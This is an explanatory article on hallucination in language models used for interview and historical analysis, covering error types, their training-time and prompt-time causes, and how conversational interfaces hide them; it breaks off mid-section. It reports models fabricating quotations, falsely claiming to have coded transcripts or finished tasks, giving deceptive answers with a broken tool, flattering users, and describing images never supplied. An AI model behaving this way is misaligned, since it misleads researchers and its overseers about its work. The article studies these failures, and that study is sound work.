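# Hallucination in Language Models Used for Interpretive Research, and Why Easy Interfaces Can Hide It

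## What interpretive research is and what counts as a hallucination in it

Interpretive researchers work out what texts or speech mean in context. Psychologists and sociologists study interviews, historians study letters and records, and discourse analysts study how people phrase things in a clinic, a parliament or an online forum. Many of these researchers now use language models, which are trained to continue text, to label passages, propose patterns and pick quotations. The models do much of this fluently, but they sometimes return a sentence that nobody said or a pattern that the material does not contain. Such output is usually called hallucination. What should count as hallucination in interpretive work depends on what an analyst does with a text.

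### From a transcript to a theme

Suppose a researcher has interviewed twelve home-care workers about a tablet that schedules their visits. In the third interview the researcher asks how a normal visit goes. The care worker's answer, invented for illustration, runs:

> The tablet says twenty minutes for Mrs Hale. My manager says it gives us more time with people. Well. I do the pills, I do the dressing, and then I sit down anyway, because she hasn't talked to anybody since Tuesday. I log it as medication. It's fine, you get used to it.

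An analyst reads this several times, alongside the rest of the interview, and attaches codes to it. A code is a short label, such as "timed visits", "sitting down anyway" or "logging talk as medication", for what a passage is about or what it does. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) gives a widely used account of the next steps. The analyst gathers all the passages under each code, sorts the codes into candidate themes, rereads the passages and then the whole data set to check whether the themes fit, and writes up the themes with supporting quotations. Methods that move from reading to codes to themes are called thematic analysis.

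A theme is a pattern of meaning that the analyst claims runs through many passages. "Care workers keep company alive by hiding it inside tasks the schedule recognises" is a theme because it makes a claim that the other eleven interviews can support or undermine. "Opinions of the tablet" is only a topic summary, the term *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* uses for a heading that a researcher could have written from the interview questions before the analysis. Readers of the finished study seldom see the transcripts, so the quotations are most of the evidence they get.

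### How a language model handles the same material

A researcher who gives this work to a model types an instruction, called the prompt, and attaches the transcripts. Software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) explains that the model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and adjusts those numbers, layer by layer, according to the surrounding tokens. The "fine" in "It's fine" therefore gets different numbers from the "fine" for an overdue library book.

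The model then writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, a selection step picks one, and the system adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The model generates a quotation in the same way as the sentences around it. Unless a separate tool copies the care worker's words, they appear correctly only because they were the probable continuation, which they often are.

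The context window is the text a model can take into account when it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Twelve one-hour interviews come to about 100,000 words, which fit in a large window but not a small one. If a collection is too big, or if the product is built that way, there is first a retrieval step, in which a search system selects passages and places only those in the window. Simons and colleagues point out that such systems rank passages by similarity, and that a measure of similarity has built-in assumptions. If the prompt is about loneliness, the passage about Mrs Hale may rank low because the care worker never uses that word, in which case the model answers without the passage.

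Temperature is a setting in the selection step that raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "medication" a probability of 0.60, "care" 0.30 and "companionship" 0.10 after "I log it as", these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the model always selects the most probable token. Low settings make repeated answers more alike, but they don't make the most probable word any more likely to be the one in the transcript.

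### Which output counts as a hallucination

In interpretive work, a hallucination can be defined as output that is false or unsupported by the source but is presented as true or as found in the source. The definition covers both falsehood and lack of support because the word has been used for both, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement the source document does not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean false statements about the world.

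Liu and colleagues argue that these uses differ only in what they take as the reference. Counting hallucinations requires stating which sources determine what is true, which parts of them the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. In an interview study, the transcripts are normally the reference, and they override whatever the model absorbed in training. If the agency's records showed that Mrs Hale's daughter visited on the Wednesday, a model that reported the care worker as saying Mrs Hale had had company since Tuesday would still be misreporting the interview, even though Mrs Hale did have company. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Augenstein and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2024, saying that judging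 factuality requires an outside authority, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) call output "intrinsic" hallucination if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it cannot be confirmed from the source. "She logs the conversation as companionship" contradicts the extract. "Mrs Hale is a widow" may well be true, but nothing in the extract confirms it. The plain descriptions are safer than these terms because the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that departs from the model's training data.

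In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the sentence calling Mrs Hale a widow gets the value "unknown", which does not automatically make it a hallucination. But analysts mostly write about what participants said, and "the care worker describes Mrs Hale as a widow" is false. Nearly every sentence in the findings of an interview study implies "according to the participants", so additions that the source cannot confirm should be counted as errors, even if they happen to be true.

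The word "hallucination" has critics. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 papers on hallucination and found that only 44 defined it. They counted 31 different ways of framing it. They also surveyed 171 researchers and practitioners. About 54 percent preferred "hallucination" or had no other term to suggest, while 40 percent of the rest, or about 18 percent of all respondents, named "fabrication". One respondent objected that "hallucination" makes a model sound like a human with senses. Another objected that "fabrication" suggests intent, and preferred "confabulation", the clinical word for a false memory produced without intent to deceive.

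In the newest proposal, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would narrow "hallucination" to confident errors, because readers of an answer that expresses doubt at least know it may be wrong. They then ask the same question again in other words and under other settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The scheme covers only part of interpretive work because it needs a known right answer. It can be applied to what the care worker logs the visit as, but not to what "It's fine" means. "Hallucination" remains the usual general term, and "fabrication" is most useful for quotations.

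### Five kinds of error

A general definition of hallucination gives someone checking forty pages of model output little to look for. Five kinds of error matter in interpretive work, and detecting each one requires a different comparison.

| Error | What a model might write | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or altered quotation | Fabricated: "I stay because nobody else will." Altered: "and then I sit down, because she hasn't talked to anybody" | The care worker never says the first. The second drops "anyway" and stops early without a mark. |
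| Attribution to the wrong speaker or document | The care worker finds that the tablet "gives us more time with people". | The words are the manager's. The care worker repeats them and answers "Well." |
| Code or theme the text does not support | Code: "medication error" | She mislabels a conversation. Nothing goes wrong with the pills. |
| Partial reading presented as a reading of the whole | "Across the twelve interviews, care workers conceal conversation from their employers." | The claim rests on the third interview alone. |
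| False account of the procedure | "I coded every transcript line by line and then checked all the codes in a second pass." | The system wrote the answer in a single run, with no second pass. |

In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot the data from five published health studies and searched the data for every quotation it returned, first whole and then in three-word fragments. They defined a quotation as modified if some words differed but the message stayed the same, and as fabricated if all or part of it did not exist in the data. Some fabrications looked like several real statements run together, though the team could not find the originals. The "modified" category is too lenient for interpretive research, because a theme can depend on a single word. The theme about hidden company depends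 on "anyway", which shows that the care worker sits down in spite of her schedule and not as the next item in her routine.

Searching the data for the quoted words can miss a wrong attribution or an unsupported theme, because the words are there. Long before anyone used a chatbot for this work, Braun and Clarke listed among the faults of human analysts claims that the data cannot support and quotations that contradict the point they illustrate. They also warned against presenting a few instances as an overarching theme. Jowsey and colleagues saw a similar partial reading in Copilot, which took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of data sets that in some cases ran past 150 pages.

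The account of procedure is the easiest of the five to overlook because it reads like a methods section. Braun and Clarke ask that what analysts say they do match what they do. Jowsey and colleagues prompted Copilot to document its whole process, but the output contained no such account. Readers can see when an account is missing, but a false account hides the gap. Current models often work as agents, carrying out a series of steps with tools, so an agent may really have opened all twelve files one by one. The log of those steps, rather than the model's statement in its answer, shows whether it did.

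### Where error ends and disagreement begins

Two competent analysts can interpret "It's fine, you get used to it" differently. One hears resignation from a care worker who has stopped expecting the schedule to leave time for talk, while the other hears someone who has made the tablet harmless and is rather pleased about it. Both can point to words in the extract, and more of the interview might favour one reading without ruling out the other. Braun and Clarke argue that analysts build themes rather than find them already in the data, and that they may work either with what a speaker plainly says or with the assumptions underneath. Jowsey and colleagues likewise accept that different researchers will find different things significant in the same data.

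None of this permits invention, because a reading is an argument about what someone's actual words mean. A third analyst who concludes that the care worker likes the tablet has a weak reading, because it rests on "It's fine" and has to explain away "Well" and "anyway". It is still a reading that colleagues can argue with, whereas an invented quotation such as "I stay because nobody else will" gives them no actual words to interpret.

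The line is less clear for transcripts, which are themselves partly interpretations. Braun and Clarke caution that added punctuation can change the meaning. If the transcriber had typed "Well, I do the pills", with a comma, the transcript would no longer show the care worker's doubt about her manager's claim. Where a recording exists, it is a better authority than the transcript.

### Small q and Big Q

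How much disagreement a study should tolerate depends on the kind of study. In 1987 the psychologists Kidder and Fine distinguished "small q" from "Big Q" qualitative research, a distinction Braun and Clarke (2024) develop in *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research*. In their account, small q researchers use qualitative techniques such as interviews and coding as procedures, often inside a larger quantitative design. They usually assume, without much discussion, that careful procedure brings them closer to one accurate description. Big Q researchers combine the techniques with a different set of values. They treat knowledge as partial and tied to a situation, and their own standpoint as a resource. They therefore emphasize reflexivity, the practice of examining how their own position and choices shape their reading.

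The two kinds of study call for different checks. *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) describes the first kind, in which several coders apply a fixed list of codes independently and then calculate how often they agree. If one coder marks the Mrs Hale passage as "workaround" and another does not, the team has a problem to fix, perhaps a vague definition. The researchers may also ask participants to confirm that the analysis is accurate. In reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own Big Q method, codes change as the analyst's understanding deepens. Neither check fits this method, because both depend on there being a correct answer outside the analysis. Researchers can still invite participants to reflect on the findings and add to them. In *Ambivalent User Needs as a Challenge and Chance*, an interview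 study about young people and gaming disorder, the team rejected agreement statistics for this reason and instead met to discuss differing readings of the same passages.

Scoring a model's codes against human codes is therefore meaningful in a small q study, but in a Big Q study a high score would show only that the model had reproduced one person's reading. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues with 419 signatories from 32 countries, goes further and argues that reflexive analysis requires a human researcher. Whether or not the letter is right, researchers can still check quotations, speakers and procedure, since a sentence the care worker never said is an error in either kind of study.

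## How a model produces a plausible but wrong reading

A model analyzing interviews with home-care workers might invent the quotation "I stay because nobody else will." Readers are unlikely to question it in a findings section because it sounds like something a home-care worker would say. Some causes of such quotations, and of themes based on them, arise while developers train the model. Others arise when the model receives the material or writes the analysis.

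### Training that rewards guessing

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers use further examples, ratings and tasks to turn it into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that post-training does too little to discourage them.

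In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid. A model that writes only valid statements must, in effect, be able to sort them too. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, minus two correction terms. One term is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, which pretraining encourages.

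Sorting is easy where the data have a pattern, as in spelling, and hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. For such facts, the proof puts the error rate at or above roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth wrong. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

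A finished product could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer instead lost 3 points, guessing would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and abstaining would be better.

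With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

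OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers a suggestive comparison for this argument about incentives, using two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two percentage points higher. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 3, the older model would average about −2.0 per question and the newer one −0.6. The comparison is only suggestive because the team did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

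Only part of this applies to an interview study. The proof about rare facts concerns recall from training. When an analyst attaches the interviews, the care worker's words are in the context window, so the model does not need to recall them, and it makes no difference how often they appeared in the training data. The model does need recall when the analyst asks for something outside the material, such as literature to cite or the identity of a minor figure in a letter. Models still often guess in these cases. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the five tested models first released in 2026 fabricated the reference in 35.3 percent of responses and got every bibliographic detail right in only 31.8 percent.

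The scoring argument applies whether or not the source is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search turns up no confident answer. Suppose an analyst asks for one quotation about loneliness from each of the twelve interviews, and the seventh contains none. Here, the equivalent of "I don't know" is "Interview 7 has no suitable passage". By the same logic, a model that learned to always give an answer is likely to supply a quotation for that interview anyway.

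A model can answer incorrectly even when the source text is in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. A related reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model could similarly miscount how often a participant says "anyway", so a word search would be safer.

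### Copying errors in quotations

A model writes a quotation one token at a time and can make an error at any token. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple estimate of the chance that it makes none. If the probability of an error is ε at every token, and errors are independent, the model reproduces a passage of *T* tokens perfectly with probability (1 − ε)^*T*.

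| Length of quotation | 99.9% accuracy per token | 99.5% accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 98% exact | 90% exact |
| 60 tokens | 94% exact | 74% exact |
| 200 tokens | 82% exact | 37% exact |

Sixty tokens are about 45 English words, an ordinary length for an interview quotation. At the first accuracy, a report with forty such quotations would contain two or three altered ones, and at the second, about ten.

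A model's accuracy per number can fall as a list grows, whereas the simple formula assumes it stays the same. Haque and colleagues asked eleven open models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into computer code. With 100 numbers, 41 percent of the runs were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were. The average share of numbers copied correctly fell from 63 percent with 100 numbers to 16 percent with 300 and 7 percent with 500.

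Decimals are harder to copy than speech because one digit gives no hint of the next, so these rates should not be applied to interviews. Grammar and meaning help a model copy a sentence accurately, but they favour any natural sentence, including one the participant did not say. For example, "And then I sit down, because she hasn't talked to anybody" still reads as natural English when the participant's "anyway" is missing.

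In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code exactly. Three small models correctly copied 41 to 77 percent of the scientific passages and 6 to 19 percent of the contract clauses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models they tested, reached 56 percent on contracts. The contract task also required models to find the right clauses and put them into a structured format, so some failures there were not ordinary misquotations.

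The team ran the models at temperature zero, which rules out random selection as the cause of the errors. They then compared the model's score for the correct next token with its score for the strongest alternative. The correct token usually scored much higher, and the errors clustered where the two scores were nearly equal. Some errors were substitutions in the middle of a passage, and others were stops in the wrong place. One model, asked for a whole laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence. For interpretive work, a premature stop can be worse than a changed word, because people often qualify what they have said in the next sentence.

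Training can improve exact copying. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave the small models extra training on these tasks, the average share of exact copies rose from 52 to 91 percent. Many current models also copy short passages well without special training. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. Software then searched the guidelines for the quotations, allowing for formatting differences and marked omissions. Eleven models quoted correctly at least 94 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5's rate rounded to 100 percent. The other three, all lightweight models, scored between 66 and 79 percent.

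Errors also build up when a model repeatedly rewrites the same document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tests 19 models across 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds of editing, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. The errors were few but severe. The same may happen when a researcher asks a model to anonymise transcripts, then tidy the punctuation, then add speaker labels. A search of the edited file could find a quotation the participant never said, so quotations can only be verified against the original transcript.

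### Expectations from training that override the text

An exact quotation can still come with a wrong reading. In an English sermon of the 1740s, an "enthusiast" is usually someone who falsely claims direct inspiration from God, but in most later writing the word means a keen amateur. A model that summarises a bishop's complaint about a preacher's "enthusiasts" might report that the bishop found the followers eager, and a reader who does not know the period would find that plausible.

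The surrounding text changes how the model represents "enthusiast", but training determined how it does so. The older sense may come through in a page of theological dispute but not in a one-line diary entry. Simons and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on contemporary text may flatten or misrepresent historical language in this way. They make a reasoned case but do not measure how often it happens.

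A model's cultural defaults may also lead it to a plausible but wrong reading. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes research in which models prompted in Arabic still produced ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where the setting called for something local. The research covered writing rather than interpretation, but a model that fills in Western details when it writes may well fill in Western motives when it explains why an interviewee deferred to an older brother.

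Background knowledge can let a model answer many questions about a source it hasn't seen. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks that test whether models understand them. Four leading models kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy. The team then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. Using only the wording of the questions and patterns in the benchmark, it beat all the leading models on new questions from the same benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

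Interview research is open to the same substitution. A model asked how care workers experience time pressure could write a respectable answer from published work on home care. The answer will look well grounded if the twelve interviews agree with that literature. It will fail where participants depart from it, as the care worker does when she sits down with Mrs Hale and logs it as medication. Researchers often do interviews to find such departures.

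A milder form of the problem is a claim that goes slightly beyond its quotation. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. Another model judged the support, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators. When support fell short, the claim usually contained an extra detail. For example, one quotation recommended telling patients that low-dose aspirin reduces the risk of preeclampsia, and the claim added that treatment starts at 12 weeks of pregnancy. Much of the shortfall came from poor quoting rather than invention, since the team found full support for 85.1 percent of the claims when it searched everything the model had read.

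The team also recorded three rarer kinds of overreach. A model may strengthen a statement, turning "should" into "must". It may widen the group, applying a finding about diabetic patients to all patients. Or it may present an association as a cause. A model that drew the theme "care workers conceal conversation from their employers" from one woman who logs a chat under the wrong heading would be both strengthening the statement and widening the group.

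Alansari and Luqman note that models fabricate less when they choose from fixed options than when they write freely. A model that assigns codes from a closed list cannot invent a sentence, but it can still pick "medication error" for the Mrs Hale passage because talk of pills and logging is usually about medication errors.

### Material the model never received or barely used

If a historian uploads forty scanned letters and one upload fails, the model may still write about all forty. Asadi and colleagues tested this kind of failure by asking models questions about images in 20 categories without sending the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

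The invented details tended to be dramatic. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. The model reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and its most frequent answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If a missing letter works the same way, the model will tend to invent dramatic contents for it.

OpenAI ran a similar test and got a very different result for GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. The system card, the safety report published with the model, attributes the improvement to training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, some with missing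 inputs or disabled tools, and rewarded answers that acknowledged this. With a broken web-browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers 61 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 11 percent of the time.

GPT-5 failed 9 percent of the time in OpenAI's test and more than 60 percent of the time in a test by Asadi and colleagues. OpenAI tested the version that reasons before answering, on one type of question, after training it for that situation. Asadi and colleagues averaged results across twenty categories. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the training works but does not extend to every kind of request. Both tests used images, so they apply most directly to scans and photographs of documents. A missing text file puts a model in a comparable position, but neither test measured that.

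Models that work as agents can open files for themselves, but they do not always do so. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper. The model reported the figures in the tables accurately, but it misdescribed the purpose of one script and based a criticism on a study design it had not checked. It wrote the accurate and invented parts with the same confidence. A single incident cannot show how often this happens, but this one involved a recent and capable model.

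Retrieval can create subtler gaps. The search software usually cuts documents into pieces, and if a piece begins just after the line that names the speaker, the model has to infer who is talking. Unless the software adds a note, nothing in the context window shows what the search left out, so a claim about a pattern "across the twelve interviews" may rest on passages from five. Published tests can understate this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues wrote their questions so that the guidelines contained the answers, and they caution that models could do worse where the evidence is absent.

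Even when all the material fits in the context window, a model may use some parts more than others. This may be why the Copilot analyses drew most of their themes from the first two or three pages, although the product could also have cut the files short. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) examines how models reason over long inputs by measuring the share of their written reasoning that consists of three-token strings copied from the prompt. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, that share rose in all seven models, from 41.5 to 70.8 percent in Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0 to 29.7 percent in a Claude model. These figures do not show how many relevant passages a model misses. They also stop at 64,000 tokens, well short of a typical project, since the twelve interviews would come to roughly 130,000.

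### Leaning towards the user's hypothesis

The prompt "Find the passages that show care workers resent the tablet" already contains a conclusion. A model can comply by reading resentment into passages that show something else, such as the weary "It's fine, you get used to it". Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Alansari and Luqman describe a related behavior, in which models modify information to suit what the user seems to want.

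Sycophancy is hard to train away because people like being agreed with. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. With GPT-5, OpenAI then cut the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to draw them out. It noted that such reductions can lower user satisfaction.

Models also accept faulty premises. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with missing information, a false premise or no possible answer. The reasoning version declined to answer 53 percent of the questions it should have declined and answered the rest, while o3 declined 44 percent. A request for passages showing resentment has a false premise if the interviews contain none.

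The premise of a request can change how a model answers it. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 the same questions about images in two ways, without supplying the images. One version asked the question as if the image were there. The other told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Accuracy was markedly lower in the second version, even though the available information was otherwise identical. The team suggests that openly asking the model to guess puts it into a more cautious mode.

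None of these experiments gave a model a set of interviews together with the analyst's hunch, so they show that the tendency exists but not how strong it is in interpretive work. It could be especially serious for Big Q researchers, because reflexivity becomes harder when a model returns their own hunch with supporting quotations.

### Explanations that do not describe the process

An analyst who doubts a code can ask the model why it chose that code. The model will generate a new explanation from the passage and the code in its context window, and this explanation may not match what led to the choice. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this reasoning comes first, it looks more like a record, but it can also omit factors that influenced the choice.

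It is usually hard to show that a model's explanation is false, because nobody knows what the model relied on. In the missing-image experiments, Asadi and colleagues removed the images, so the models could not have relied on them. The models still justified their answers by describing what they supposedly saw, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with real images. Some of the answers were correct, but they could not have come from the visual evidence the models cited, because there was none. Mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy, which suggests that the models relied partly on patterns they had learned from it, though they seldom mentioned such shortcuts.

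OpenAI has looked for a different mismatch, between a model's written reasoning and its response to the user. In a large sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, an automated monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. In a separate check, 81 percent of the responses it flagged were real cases, and it caught 84 percent of the real cases. The monitor depends on the written reasoning, so it can miss cases where that reasoning is misleading.

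o3 sometimes produced false claims that it had taken actions or finished tasks. A false statement such as "I coded every transcript line by line" would be the same kind of claim. OpenAI attributes some of this behaviour to training in which a fallible grader rewarded answers that only looked successful. The problem with guessing is similar, because in both cases the model is rewarded for appearing to have done the work.

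A model's rationale can still be useful as an argument. If it cites the word "anyway" as evidence for the code "workaround", the analyst can reread the passage and decide whether "anyway" supports the code. The rationale may be sound even if it had no part in producing the code.

### Which errors follow, and which causes have weakened

| Cause | Errors it mainly produces | In recent models |
|---|---|---|
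| Reward for guessing | Fabricated quotations | Weaker where developers train models to abstain; still strong when there is no source |
| Token-by-token copying | Altered quotations | Much weaker for short passages, except in small models; still a problem in repeated rewriting |
| Expectations from training | Unsupported codes and themes | No clear evidence of weakening |
| Missing or little-used material | Partial readings, wrong speakers, fabricated quotations | Much weaker in OpenAI's own tests; still common in others |
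| Leaning towards the user | Unsupported themes, one-sided choice of passages | Weaker in OpenAI's test; not measured on interviews |
| Unreliable self-explanation | False accounts of procedure | Less frequent, but not gone |

Models have improved most on errors that software can detect. Software can check whether a quotation matches its source or whether a tool returned an error, and developers can reward a model on the basis of millions of such checks. No comparable check exists for whether "It's fine" expresses resignation, or whether a bishop who wrote of "enthusiasts" meant only that they were eager. More training of this kind should therefore improve quotations more than interpretations.

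Working without sources is still unsafe with newer models. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares memoir entries written by language models with the documented record of the life they describe. In the original set, written by 2025 models, 96.7 percent of the entries failed verification. When current models from two companies received the same inputs and no source material, the entries for every sampled day failed. A failed check means only that the records did not confirm the scene. Some of the scenes may have happened, but a historian could not cite any of them.

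## Why errors are easy to miss in a conversational interface

A researcher can get themes and quotations from a chatbot without knowing anything about token probabilities, retrieval or sycophancy. Simons and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accessibility and literacy, where literacy means knowing how a model works and where it fails. A researcher can have a chatbot summarise, classify or extract text by giving it an instruction in plain language, with no programming. Models of the BERT family, which mostly classify text rather than write it, require more skill because the researcher has to build them into a chain of software steps and usually has to train them further for the task. In return, the researcher has more control and can inspect more of what the model does.

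The extra work of setting up a BERT model also gives researchers a way to test it. To have the model find workarounds in the home-care interviews, they must first label a set of passages by hand, and they can hold some of these back as a test. A chatbot will list workarounds before anyone has labelled anything, and nothing in the chat window prompts the user to test the list. Simons and colleagues warn that fluent, confident output can hide inaccuracies, and that features such as web search can add to a false sense of reliability, though they support this with argument rather than an experiment.

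Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, interviewed twenty qualitative and mixed-method researchers in the summer of 2024, sixteen of them PhD students. Fourteen were already exploring language models for collecting or analysing data, and they mentioned ChatGPT more than any other tool. In introducing the study, the team calls the chat interface intuitive but "completely unguided". This is their own assessment, not a finding from the interviews, but it is understandable. Software made for qualitative analysis has separate places for documents, codes and notes, whereas a chat window has a single box that accepts "find the themes" as readily as a careful protocol.

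*AI Literacy for Research*, a post by GCDI, a digital research group at the City University of New York, treats every prompt as a small analysis protocol. Even a vague prompt sets the unit of analysis, the form of the output and the standard of evidence, whether or not the researcher has thought about them. When the prompt doesn't specify a standard of evidence, GCDI warns, the model often returns confident interpretations that sound like research but are hard to audit.

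None of this shows that people miss more errors in a chat window. Four explanations are commonly given for why they might. Readers may take fluent prose as a sign of accuracy, or a friendly tone may make them more likely to agree. The interface may hide the sources, settings and gaps they would need to see. An answer that looks finished may also replace the slow reading during which analysts used to notice mistakes. Most chat products combine all four features, so the most informative studies change one and hold the others constant.

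### Long and fluent answers

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, used members of their own team to study which errors people overlook. One researcher put 23 prompts to four chatbots over three rounds and removed the chatbots' names from the answers. Three others evaluated the answers, and two more also evaluated them and then analysed the evaluations. The first round had ten prompts about real events, and the second had seven about everyday problems, such as a passenger's rights when a bus is late. The six prompts in the last round were meant to mislead, for example by asking about a summit that never took place.

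The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were relevant. When asked about the late bus, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's LeChat wrote 386, but Gemini's information was not proportionally better. One comment criticised a clear and complete answer for being too brief. Evaluators also confused separate criteria, and could judge an answer's depth when asked about its correctness. An analyst who fills in a five-item checklist for a model's themes could likewise record the same overall impression for every item.

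One prompt in the last round was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this, although they knew the study's purpose and were asked on that round's form to look for errors.

The study cannot show that fluency caused these lapses, because it never compared a fluent answer with a clumsy one of equal accuracy. It also had only three evaluators, and they often disagreed. For one answer about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest possible score for relevance, another gave the middle score and the third gave the highest.

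*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to wrong answers from AI systems, provides better controlled evidence. In a large preregistered experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), adding an explanation made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate what language models know, and that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. Oliveira and colleagues report that, in the same work by Steyvers, longer answers raised confidence even when they were less accurate.

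These experiments are fairly strong evidence that style and length affect whether people believe answers to factual questions. None of them used interview analysis, but the effect plausibly extends to it. A paragraph explaining why "It's fine, you get used to it" expresses resignation probably makes that reading more convincing, whether or not the rest of the interview supports it.

### A warm manner

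*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that separates a chatbot's tone from its content. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice factual questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw warm rewrites that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

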